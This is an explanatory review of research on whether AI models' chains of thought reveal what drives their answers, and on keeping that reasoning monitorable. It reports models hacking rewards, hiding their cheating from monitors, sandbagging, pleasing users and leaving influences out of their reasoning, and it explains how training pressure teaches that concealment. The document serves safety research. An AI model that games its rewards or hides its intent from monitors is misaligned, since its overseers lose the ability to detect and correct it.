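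Models trained to reason seem to mention hints more often. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, QwQ 32B scored 81.7% on the Stanford professor hint, compared with 43.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger model without that training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 43.8 points on a hint that presented the answer as unethically obtained. The study also penalizes a model that ignores the hint and keeps the correct answer without mentioning the hint. This standard is debatable because the hint may not have influenced the answer.

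*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the usual practice of calling a chain of thought unfaithful when a hint changes the answer and the text doesn't mention the hint. That practice assumes a network's computation could be written out completely as a series of steps. A chain of thought might accurately describe most of what determined the answer but omit one influence. The objection weakens any claim that a model's written reasoning is false in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about the omitted influence.

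The test is also becoming harder to run on strong models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 uses such hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings "essentially not at all". When a model ignores a hint, researchers can't check whether its written reasoning discloses the hint's influence.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for solutions in which a model takes a clearly illogical shortcut without disclosing it. Human checkers confirmed such shortcuts in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to 13 of 69 questions without extended reasoning and 5 of 114 with it, and in R1's answers to 2 of 172. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a separate conversation to grade its own steps, it flagged a step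 as illogical in all 13 bad solutions written without extended reasoning, but also in 40 of the other 56. This is weak evidence for the researchers' view that the strongest models know when they are making such errors.

### Reasoning that the model needs

Most hint tests use questions that a model can answer without a chain of thought. The model may settle on the hinted answer before it writes anything and then write a justification. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that this explains the earlier failures. When a problem is too hard to solve in one pass, the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so a monitor should be able to see what the model is doing.

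METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) supports this view. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using the clue.

But a chain of thought can be necessary for solving a problem without recording everything that affected the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three hard classification tasks: diagnosing thyroid conditions from clinical records, diagnosing 48 other conditions from interviews with patients, and guessing an Olympic athlete's sport from details such as height and host city. Each task had many possible answers, so models were rarely right by luck.

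The researchers made the model answer immediately, and counted a chain of thought as necessary if the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. They then removed one fact from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model reached the correct answer with and without that fact. For each comparison, they sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought per condition.

The share of correct answers that depended on the fact is at least:

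(success rate with the fact − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the fact

Suppose a model reaches the right diagnosis in 50% of attempts when the record includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then the patient's sex influenced at least 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, of the correct diagnoses. If the model used it as a reason in its chain of thought for only 2% of those diagnoses, the score is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1, out of a maximum of 1. An AI judge read the chains of thought and counted a fact only if the model used it in its reasoning, not if the model simply copied it from the record.

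Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, scored close to zero on two facts in the thyroid task. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct answers, and a record entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%, but the chains almost never used either as a reason. In the other medical task, the chains also left out much of the influence of age and sex. Scores for two more facts, a family history of anaemia and the Olympic host city, were below 1, but chance could explain those results.

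One possible explanation is that the model used its chain of thought for other parts of the diagnosis and considered the patient's sex only at the end, in a single pass. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains written without the fact in the prompt and found the point where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the fact to the prompt, kept the network's internal state for the existing chain unchanged, and had the model answer. The patient's sex had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine entry about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have come earlier, while the model was writing the chain, even though the chain didn't give these facts as reasons.

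This result is compatible with those of Emmons and METR, because their models had to spend many steps on what the monitor was looking for. Bürger and colleagues haven't tested such cases, but they expect monitoring to work in them as long as the model's text stays legible and training hasn't taught it to hide its reasoning. A plan to break into a computer system probably needs many written steps, while a slight preference for male job applicants could affect every step of an assessment without needing one of its own. If the prediction is right, models have to reveal their most elaborate plans to carry them out, and developers would need special training mainly to expose subtler influences.

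The study has several limits. It examined only harmless influences, and the largest of its four models had 31 billion parameters, partly because the experiments took about 5,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The score doesn't penalise false claims, so a model could score perfectly by listing every fact in the record as important. The researchers also had to assume that any fact with a sizeable effect on the answer was important enough to mention. Their measure of necessity is weakened because a reasoning model made to answer immediately may do worse than it would if trained to do so, as with the models in He and colleagues' tests.

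### What it costs to split a question into parts

None of these results measures how making a model's reasoning more faithful affects its accuracy. Hint tests measure only whether a model mentions an influence. Bürger and colleagues compared accuracy with and without a chain of thought, but they did not try to make the chains more faithful. To measure the effect, researchers have to change the model or the way it reasons and then test both its faithfulness and its accuracy.

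Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this by splitting questions into parts. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes a question about when each band formed, answers 1996 and 2004, and compares the dates. In one version, it writes the smaller questions and their answers in a single text. In the other, it answers each smaller question in a separate conversation that doesn't include the original question, then uses the answers to reach a conclusion. The researchers tested the methods on 1,200 questions from four datasets.

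| | Ordinary chain of thought | Parts answered in one text | Parts answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

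Answering the parts of a question separately gave the best results on all three tests of faithfulness, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with an ordinary chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning. An ordinary chain of thought raised that by 6.3 points, and answering the parts separately lost two thirds of the gain. On elementary science questions, the separate method did worse than answering directly. Some of the loss came from smaller questions that made no sense on their own, which further training might fix. Answering all the parts in one text barely lowered accuracy, but its faithfulness results were mixed, since the user's suggestion misled the model more than it did with an ordinary chain of thought.

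The separate method becomes the more accurate one when the prompt is misleading, because the separation that hides useful context also hides bad suggestions. If the user suggests a wrong answer, subtracting the losses in the table leaves the separate method about 73% accurate and the ordinary chain of thought about 65%. The last row of the table therefore measures resistance to bias as much as honesty, since the user influences the model less but the model is no more willing to admit that influence.

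### Training for reasoning that others can follow

A newer method trains the model itself. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gave each partial version to three other models to finish. The original model earned a point each time one of them reached its answer, right or wrong, for a maximum of nine. The idea is that other models should be able to reach the same answer if the reasoning really leads to it.

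Training on this reward alone made two models with about 14 billion parameters mention hints more often but solve fewer problems. Adding three points for a correct answer helped little, because the two aims competed within one reward. The researchers' preferred method, REMUL, trains for agreement first and then separately on correct final answers, leaving the reasoning text out of the second stage. These are averages over four sets of reasoning problems. "Hints" is the share of switched answers in which the model cited the hint:

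| Training | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Qwen3-14B hints | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Mentioning hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 47.4% | 65.6% |

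Sivakumaran and colleagues present REMUL as improving both faithfulness and accuracy, and it does improve both over the untrained models. But REMUL includes training on correct answers, which a developer who wanted only accuracy would do anyway. With REMUL, Qwen3 was 1.0 points less accurate than when trained for correctness alone, and Phi-4 was 1.6 points less accurate. On the largest set, 3,259 logic puzzles, the gap for Qwen3 was 2.6 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. The models trained with REMUL did cite hints about 4 or 5 points more often.

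The bottom row shows a larger loss of accuracy. Rewarding the model directly for mentioning hints produced the largest gain in honesty about them, but left accuracy more than 7 points lower than training for correctness did. That reward gave the model no incentive to answer correctly, so some of the loss may come from neglecting accuracy rather than from honesty itself.

The extra models are needed only during training, so the finished model runs on its own. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), earlier ways of rewarding faithful reasoning also typically need a second model during training to predict, judge or monitor the first.

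### Teaching a model to admit reward hacking

Turpin and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how training scores answers instead of doing the intended task. Honesty matters more in this case than a correct explanation of a quiz answer. The researchers deliberately built a flaw into their training environment. On 90% of questions, a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by giving that answer. Nearly any model will learn to follow such hints, so the researchers tried to make the model disclose that it was following them.

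Before this training, the researchers found cases in which Llama 3.1 8B had followed a hint without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4 edited the reasoning Llama had written without the hint so that it reached the hinted answer and gave the hint as the reason. The researchers then trained Llama on the edited examples, which covered only two kinds of hint. The figures below for admissions and undetected hacks come from five other kinds. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of Llama to ignore hints and left a third unchanged.

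| | No preparation | Taught to ignore hints | Taught to admit using hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted the hint's influence, after training on the flawed reward | 11% | 1% | 94% |
| Responses that were undetected reward hacks | 88% | 99% | 6% |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions, before the flawed reward | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions, afterwards | About 65% | About 60% | About 63% |

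Teaching the model to admit using hints lowered its accuracy by 3 points at first. After training on the flawed reward, it was about 2 points less accurate than the unprepared copy. Turpin and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't affect final performance, but their test set had only 1,000 questions, too few to distinguish a 2-point loss from chance, so the method could still reduce accuracy slightly. The flawed reward itself lowered accuracy more, by 7 to 11 points in all three copies.

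The honest copy still followed the hints almost every time, but a monitor could now notice this, and a developer could then repair the reward. Penalising the admissions instead risks teaching the model to hide them. The admissions also became less informative during training. By the end, nearly every response said the model had used a hint, which was accurate in an environment where it nearly always did but would cause false alarms elsewhere. The researchers warn that on harder tasks, a model that has learned to discuss reward hacks might find some it would otherwise have missed.

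Hase and Potts (*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, 2026) used much larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters. They rewarded a chain of thought if another model could read it and correctly predict what the first model would answer without the hint. This penalises falsely admitting to a hint's influence as well as failing to admit it. The score for detecting that influence, which combines catching real cases with avoiding false alarms, rose by about 35 points. The training did not carry over to hints against an answer rather than for one.

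Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before this training, but they gained more from it. None of the five central results that Hase and Potts list concerns the model's own accuracy, so they can't show whether the gain in faithfulness lowered it. The accuracy figures for trained models come from Turpin and colleagues and from Sivakumaran and colleagues, whose models had 8 to about 14 billion parameters.

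## What does it cost to keep reasoning monitorable during training?

A monitor looking for cheating can manage with much less than a complete account of how a model reached its answer. In a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a monitor learns from the chains of thought that ordinary training produces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the work, describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In each one, a second model acts as the monitor and has to work out something about the first model's behaviour. The evaluations use three kinds of test:

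- Intervention tests change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to detect that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems that have only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests look for something that researchers can reliably check in the output, such as code that cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict whether the output has that property.

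### How the score works

The monitorability score is the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag). A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cheating attempts and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every cheating attempt but clears no honest ones, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags half of all attempts at random scores 0.25.

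Accuracy would be a poor substitute for the monitorability score because cheating is often rare. If 10 of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its monitorability score is 0.

Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. To estimate the share of hinted answers that are due to the hint, the researchers use the same formula that Bürger and colleagues used for facts in a medical record. If that share is two thirds, a monitor that flags two thirds of the hinted answers gets the maximum score for its true positive rate.

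This correction is sensitive to chance. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled each question only 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. With so few samples, an intervention that does nothing will seem to have a positive effect about half the time, and the monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that didn't exist. The original paper kept all these questions, so one test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly, seemed to show monitorability falling late in a training run. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the intervention worked and the rest to calculate the score. With this method, too few questions qualify after about step 600 to report a score, so the test can't show whether monitorability declined after that point.

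### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

Models that reason for longer are easier to monitor. In almost every setting OpenAI tried, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at the model's actions and answers. Monitoring failed most clearly on a test based on Scruples, a collection of ethical dilemmas, where monitors mostly couldn't tell when a model was trying to please the user.

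OpenAI also followed two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1. Average monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, but it declined on some tasks. On graduate-level science questions with planted hints, the chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell. A model can use a hint without reasoning about it at length, so training for correct answers does little to preserve mentions of the hint. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise found that gains in monitorability from such training are not universal and depend strongly on the training data.

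OpenAI trained models of different sizes, using a hundredfold range of computation for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. At the same level of capability, smaller models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor than larger ones. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well.

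### The monitorability tax

These results suggest that developers can gain monitorability by running a smaller model for longer instead of a large model with brief reasoning. In an invented example, a large model solves 70% of a set of problems with brief reasoning. A smaller one also reaches 70%, but only by writing so much that it uses three times the computation. With that much computation, the large model would have solved 72%. Choosing the smaller model therefore means using 200% more computation for the same capability, or giving up 2 percentage points of capability for the same computation.

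OpenAI calls both of these a "monitorability tax". It describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as much larger. Its chart shows the extra computation for particular pairs of models, but its text gives no overall figure to compare with the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured. The calculation also leaves out the time users spend waiting for a longer answer.

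The exchange works when the developer would otherwise have run the large model at low effort. If the large model can barely solve a problem at full effort, there may be no smaller model that can replace it. OpenAI also measured capability on the kinds of problems it had trained the models on, and says the trade-off could change on less familiar tasks.

Questioning the model afterwards takes less compute. OpenAI kept the original reasoning in the model's context and asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The model's chain of thought in response gave the monitor useful extra evidence, especially when the original reasoning was short, but its final answer was less revealing. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. Developers can limit the questioning to suspicious cases, so most requests would need no extra compute.

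### Punishing a model for its thoughts

If a monitor can spot a model's plan to cheat, developers can penalise the model for writing it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). According to OpenAI's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, training a model not to think about reward hacking "may boost performance in the short run". But this training didn't eliminate all the misbehaviour, and it could make the model hide its intent.

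The rewards explain why. Suppose a coding task gives 1 point when the tests pass, and a monitor takes 1 point away when the chain of thought mentions cheating:

| What the model does | Points from tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

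At first, the model usually writes out its plan when it cheats, so penalising these plans discourages cheating and makes honest solutions more likely. But when the model can't solve a problem honestly, it can earn a point only by cheating without mentioning it. Once it happens to do this, training reinforces the behaviour.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to pass the coding tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They selected one version for study because it hid its cheating so well. It cheated in 86.3% of its solutions, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those. These figures show how bad the problem can get, but not how often it happens.

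If developers directly reward readable or well-behaved reasoning, they may get text that looks better but reveals less. If they don't, they have to accept whatever reasoning the model develops when trained for correct answers.

The danger depends on what developers reward. Max Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) link concealment to cases where the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output, as in the table. DeepSeek-AI's reward for staying in one language is probably less risky, because a plan to cheat is no harder to spot in English than in a mixture of English and Chinese. A reward for reasoning that sounds honest is more dangerous, because a model can earn it by leaving things out.

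Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on chains of thought. This also keeps the monitor useful as a test, because once a developer has trained a model to satisfy a monitor, a clean result from that monitor is weak evidence of how the model behaves.

### Pressure that comes through the answer

Rewarding a model only for its answers can still change its chain of thought, as Jacob Drori and colleagues argued in *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2025). The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns in one can spread to the other. If training teaches a model to leave embarrassing details out of its answers, it may start leaving them out of its reasoning too. The reasoning also influences the answer. An attempt that discusses a forbidden shortcut in its reasoning is more likely to mention it in the answer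 and lose reward, so training favours attempts whose reasoning never mentions the shortcut.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether a badly designed reward is enough to cause the problem. They trained three open models, with about 20 to 120 billion parameters, on rewards that contradicted the task:

| Task | Instruction or intent | What the flawed reward favoured |
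|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Going over the limit |
| Judging two responses that people liked equally | Score them equally | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Claude |
| Coding | Pass every test | Passing some tests and failing at least one |

By the end of training, the models followed the flawed reward in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. But the monitor flagged just 18% of the hacking attempts, and the average monitorability score on the intervention measure was 0.13. In the writing task, some models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that much. In some coding runs, the chain of thought shrank to phrases like "Output code". A more capable monitor helped only where the reasoning contained useful evidence, such as a draft of the faulty program.

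A model doesn't need a long series of steps to write too much or favour Gemini, so these results fit the earlier evidence that simple influences are the easiest to omit from the chain of thought. They are weaker evidence about elaborate plans. They do show that a mistake in the reward can remove much of a monitor's value, even if the developer never directly rewards or penalises the chain of thought.

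Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to work out what the reward really favours and teach the model to say so. After a first training run, another model compares high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and suggests descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the description that most improves an untrained model's reward. They then restart training from the original model, with that description in the prompt for half the attempts. The model learns to produce the resulting text without the description in its prompt.

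The monitor caught 85% of cases, up from 18%. The intervention score rose by 0.24, to 0.37. A second score, which measures whether the monitor could tell which reward had trained the model, rose by 0.42, to 0.59. The method requires a second reinforcement learning run and causes more false alarms, mainly in the judging task, where the monitor began to flag models that had learned the correct reward. Most of the models still hacked after the retraining, although a developer who reads the description can repair the reward.

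Other common training choices may also matter, such as a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from how it originally wrote. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model trained with the penalty cheated while its reasoning suggested otherwise, whereas the one trained without it reasoned openly about cheating. This is only one pair of runs, but a possible explanation is that the penalty kept the reasoning close to that of the original model, which had not learned to cheat.

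### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have scored chains of thought by accident. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

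Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is evidence that the model was not using a hidden code in its mathematical reasoning, but the test can't detect reasoning that the model never wrote down.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two earlier incidents. A separate error exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains near the end of its training, and Opus 4's chains were exposed apparently because Anthropic had not made preventing this a clear priority. Redwood estimates that noticing the later error in the 4.6 models should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a reasonably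 reliable process for preventing such errors would take a couple of person-weeks. Redwood calls this wild speculation, but if it is even roughly right, this part of keeping reasoning monitorable takes very little work compared with training a frontier model.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported a similar mistake, found with a new automated scanner. In some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, the models grading the attempts could read the chain of thought. GPT-5.5 was not affected. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

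OpenAI gave two main reasons to think the damage was small. Letting the grader see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the model's monitorability score. Redwood's reviewer said this evidence removed 80% of the extra worry the incident had caused about deploying these models.

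The tests could still miss changes in rare thoughts. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes only those, about 15 in every million training attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing its monitorability score. A frontier training run is so large that even this share might exceed the amount of training in most published experiments on concealment. The reviewer put the chance that the error had suppressed such statements at roughly 3%, and thought the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage.

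Redwood also suspects that accidentally grading the chain of thought isn't the main pressure on these models. OpenAI trains some models on text from earlier ones, which could pass on undesirable behavior, and rewards for answers can also affect the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answers. If Redwood is right, even a perfect ban on grading the chain of thought would remove only part of the problem.

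### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train for monitorability directly, but without using a monitor that the model could learn to fool. Their method rewards a chain of thought for making the model's own output more predictable. Suppose an output has an 80% probability after the chain that produced it, but only 10% after each of three other chains written for the same question. Knowing the first chain makes the output much easier to predict, so that chain gets a high reward. If the output is equally likely after all four chains, the reward is zero. A second term limits how far the model can change the output that follows from a given chain, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

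They first used the method to repair a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B that they had made too terse by training it to write less. That training had lowered an AI judge's average rating of the model's reasoning on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME math problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction. The researchers report that accuracy on AIME and a broad knowledge test stayed the same or improved.

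They also applied the method to the small coding model that had learned to hide its cheating:

| | Before | Full method | Without the limit on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Solutions that really worked | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheating solutions the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other solutions it wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

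With the full method, the monitorability score rises from about 0.01 to 0.36, though the monitor still misses more than half of the remaining cheats. The model also produces many more working solutions, but it had been trained into cheating and was returning to solutions it could already write, so this gain doesn't mean the method makes an ordinary model better at coding.

For models whose reasoning needs no repair, the main drawback is longer reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's chains of reasoning on the science questions grew from 71 sentences to 81 or 115, depending on how much change the researchers allowed. The share of chains with at least one passage that measurably affected the answer rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The gains were clearer on three safety tests with a smaller model, and monitors became better at predicting whether a response would be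 unsafe.

### The capability that developers give up

Nobody appears to have measured how much capability a frontier developer gives up by not putting direct training pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI's remark that such pressure may improve performance in the short run suggests that the loss isn't always zero.

The closest figures come from small models. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a model rewarded for its reasoning steps solved 63.7% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 53.8% for one rewarded only for final answers. A developer who refused to score any reasoning would give up 10 points there, about a third of the gain from training with step rewards. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to frontier models, because rewards for final answers alone produced R1-Zero's large gains on much harder problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also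 notes that step rewards are easier to exploit if badly designed.

Some kinds of training pressure reduce accuracy, so a developer loses none by avoiding them. For example, many developers penalise long reasoning to save tokens. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that these penalties always reduced performance, and that stronger ones made accuracy fall faster during training. Anwar and colleagues found that a length penalty also made reasoning harder to monitor. Dropping the penalty would therefore improve both accuracy and monitorability, but it would use more computation.

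Leaving a model's written reasoning alone during training can protect only the reasoning that the model still writes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out that frontier models can increasingly work without writing out their reasoning.

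## Would models do better if they reasoned without words?

A model that skips written reasoning still has to finish its hidden reasoning in one pass through its layers. A developer could remove that limit with a network that carries its internal numbers from one reasoning step to the next without turning them into text. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or "neuralese". If it made models far more capable, requiring them to reason in text would mean giving up a lot of capability. Nearly all the evidence comes from prototypes much smaller than commercial models.

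### Seventeen bits against 65,536

The usual argument for latent reasoning starts from how little information a token can carry. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. The model bases that choice on a vector, a long list of internal numbers. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only the generated token goes back to the first layer, so the model has to write down any intermediate result or work it out again before its early layers can use it.

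Both numbers are upper limits. A token carries 17 bits only when all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, and most words in ordinary prose are far easier to guess. The vector holds 65,536 bits of useful information only if the network responds differently to every possible pattern, even two that differ only in the last digit of one number.

Many problems also don't need that much capacity. The order of the five cups, for example, can be stored in 7 bits. On problems with more to remember, the model can write more, and a chain of 4,000 tokens has about the same maximum capacity as the vector. The bandwidth argument therefore suggests that latent reasoning would save tokens on some problems, but it doesn't show that latent reasoning would let a model solve problems it can't solve in text.

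### Feeding a thought back in

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with a method called Coconut. Coconut uses the network's last internal state, which they call a continuous thought, as the next input instead of picking a token and feeding it back in. After a fixed number of these thoughts, the model returns to text and writes its answer.

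The model learns to do this in stages, starting with ordinary worked solutions. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts and train the model to predict the rest of the solution. They replace the second step, then the third, until no written reasoning is left. The continuous thoughts are trained only to help the model predict the text that follows, and nothing specifies what they should contain.

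The researchers tested Coconut with GPT-2, a small older model, on grade-school math and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they made up. Each puzzle has many statements like "every yumpus is a rempus", and the model has to chain some of them together to reach the right conclusion.

| Method | Grade-school mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
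| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, but with no continuous thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts, but without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

In mathematics, Coconut improved accuracy two thirds as much as written reasoning did and used a third as many tokens, counting each continuous thought as a token. Its accuracy was almost 9 percentage points lower than that of written reasoning.

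Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on the logic puzzles, but most of that improvement came from gradually removing the written steps during training, not from continuous thoughts. A model that went through the same training stages but answered without any intermediate thoughts scored 95.5%. Written reasoning was also an unusually weak baseline here, since it barely beat answering immediately.

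### Several paths at once

Hao and colleagues think continuous thoughts help with puzzles like these because one vector can represent several possible next steps. In one puzzle, the character Alex could be a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus or a grimpus. When the researchers made the model switch to words after one continuous thought, its most probable next step was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. When it switched after two, it gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through "grimpus". The model had apparently still represented the less likely path after the first thought, whereas a written chain would probably have continued only from "lempus".

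A theoretical result supports this interpretation. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, summarise a proof by Zhu and colleagues about checking whether one point in a network of links can be reached from another. The number of continuous thoughts grows in proportion to the size of the problem, whereas the number of written steps grows with its square, so a problem ten times larger would take about ten times as many thoughts but a hundred times as many written steps. A continuous thought can follow several links at once. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E and F. A vector can represent B and C together as the sum of their two vectors, and the next step can turn that into the sum for D, E and F.

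A written chain can also follow several paths by listing them. The theorem concerns the length of reasoning required, so it predicts a saving in tokens or time, and it shows only that suitable networks exist. The experiment with Alex is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ordinary model also spreads its probabilities over several next words when it is unsure. A model that scores 95.5% without continuous thoughts doesn't need them to search most of these puzzles.

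### Running the same layers again

Coconut passes an internal state from one position in the text to the next, while recurrent depth repeats layers at the same position before the model writes its next token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model and trained it on 800 billion tokens.

The model has eight layers. The first two convert the text into internal numbers, the next four form a block that the model can repeat, and the last two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. Each repetition receives the previous one's output along with the converted text, so the original input stays available throughout. The number of repetitions varied during training and averaged 32. With 32 repetitions, a token goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers.

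More loops gave better answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the model scored 24.1% with one loop, 32.5% with eight and 38.2% with 32. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 0% with one loop and 34.8% with 32, or 42.1% under more lenient marking. The model wrote out its reasoning in the mathematics test, so the loops helped it write a chain of thought rather than replacing one.

The single-loop scores exaggerate the benefit of looping, because the model was rarely trained with so few loops. Geiping and colleagues therefore also trained a version that always went through the block once. After 180 billion training tokens, this version scored 1.8% on the mathematics test, while the looped model scored 9.0%. But the looped model sent each token through more than 16 times as many layers, so this comparison doesn't show whether looping is a good use of computation.

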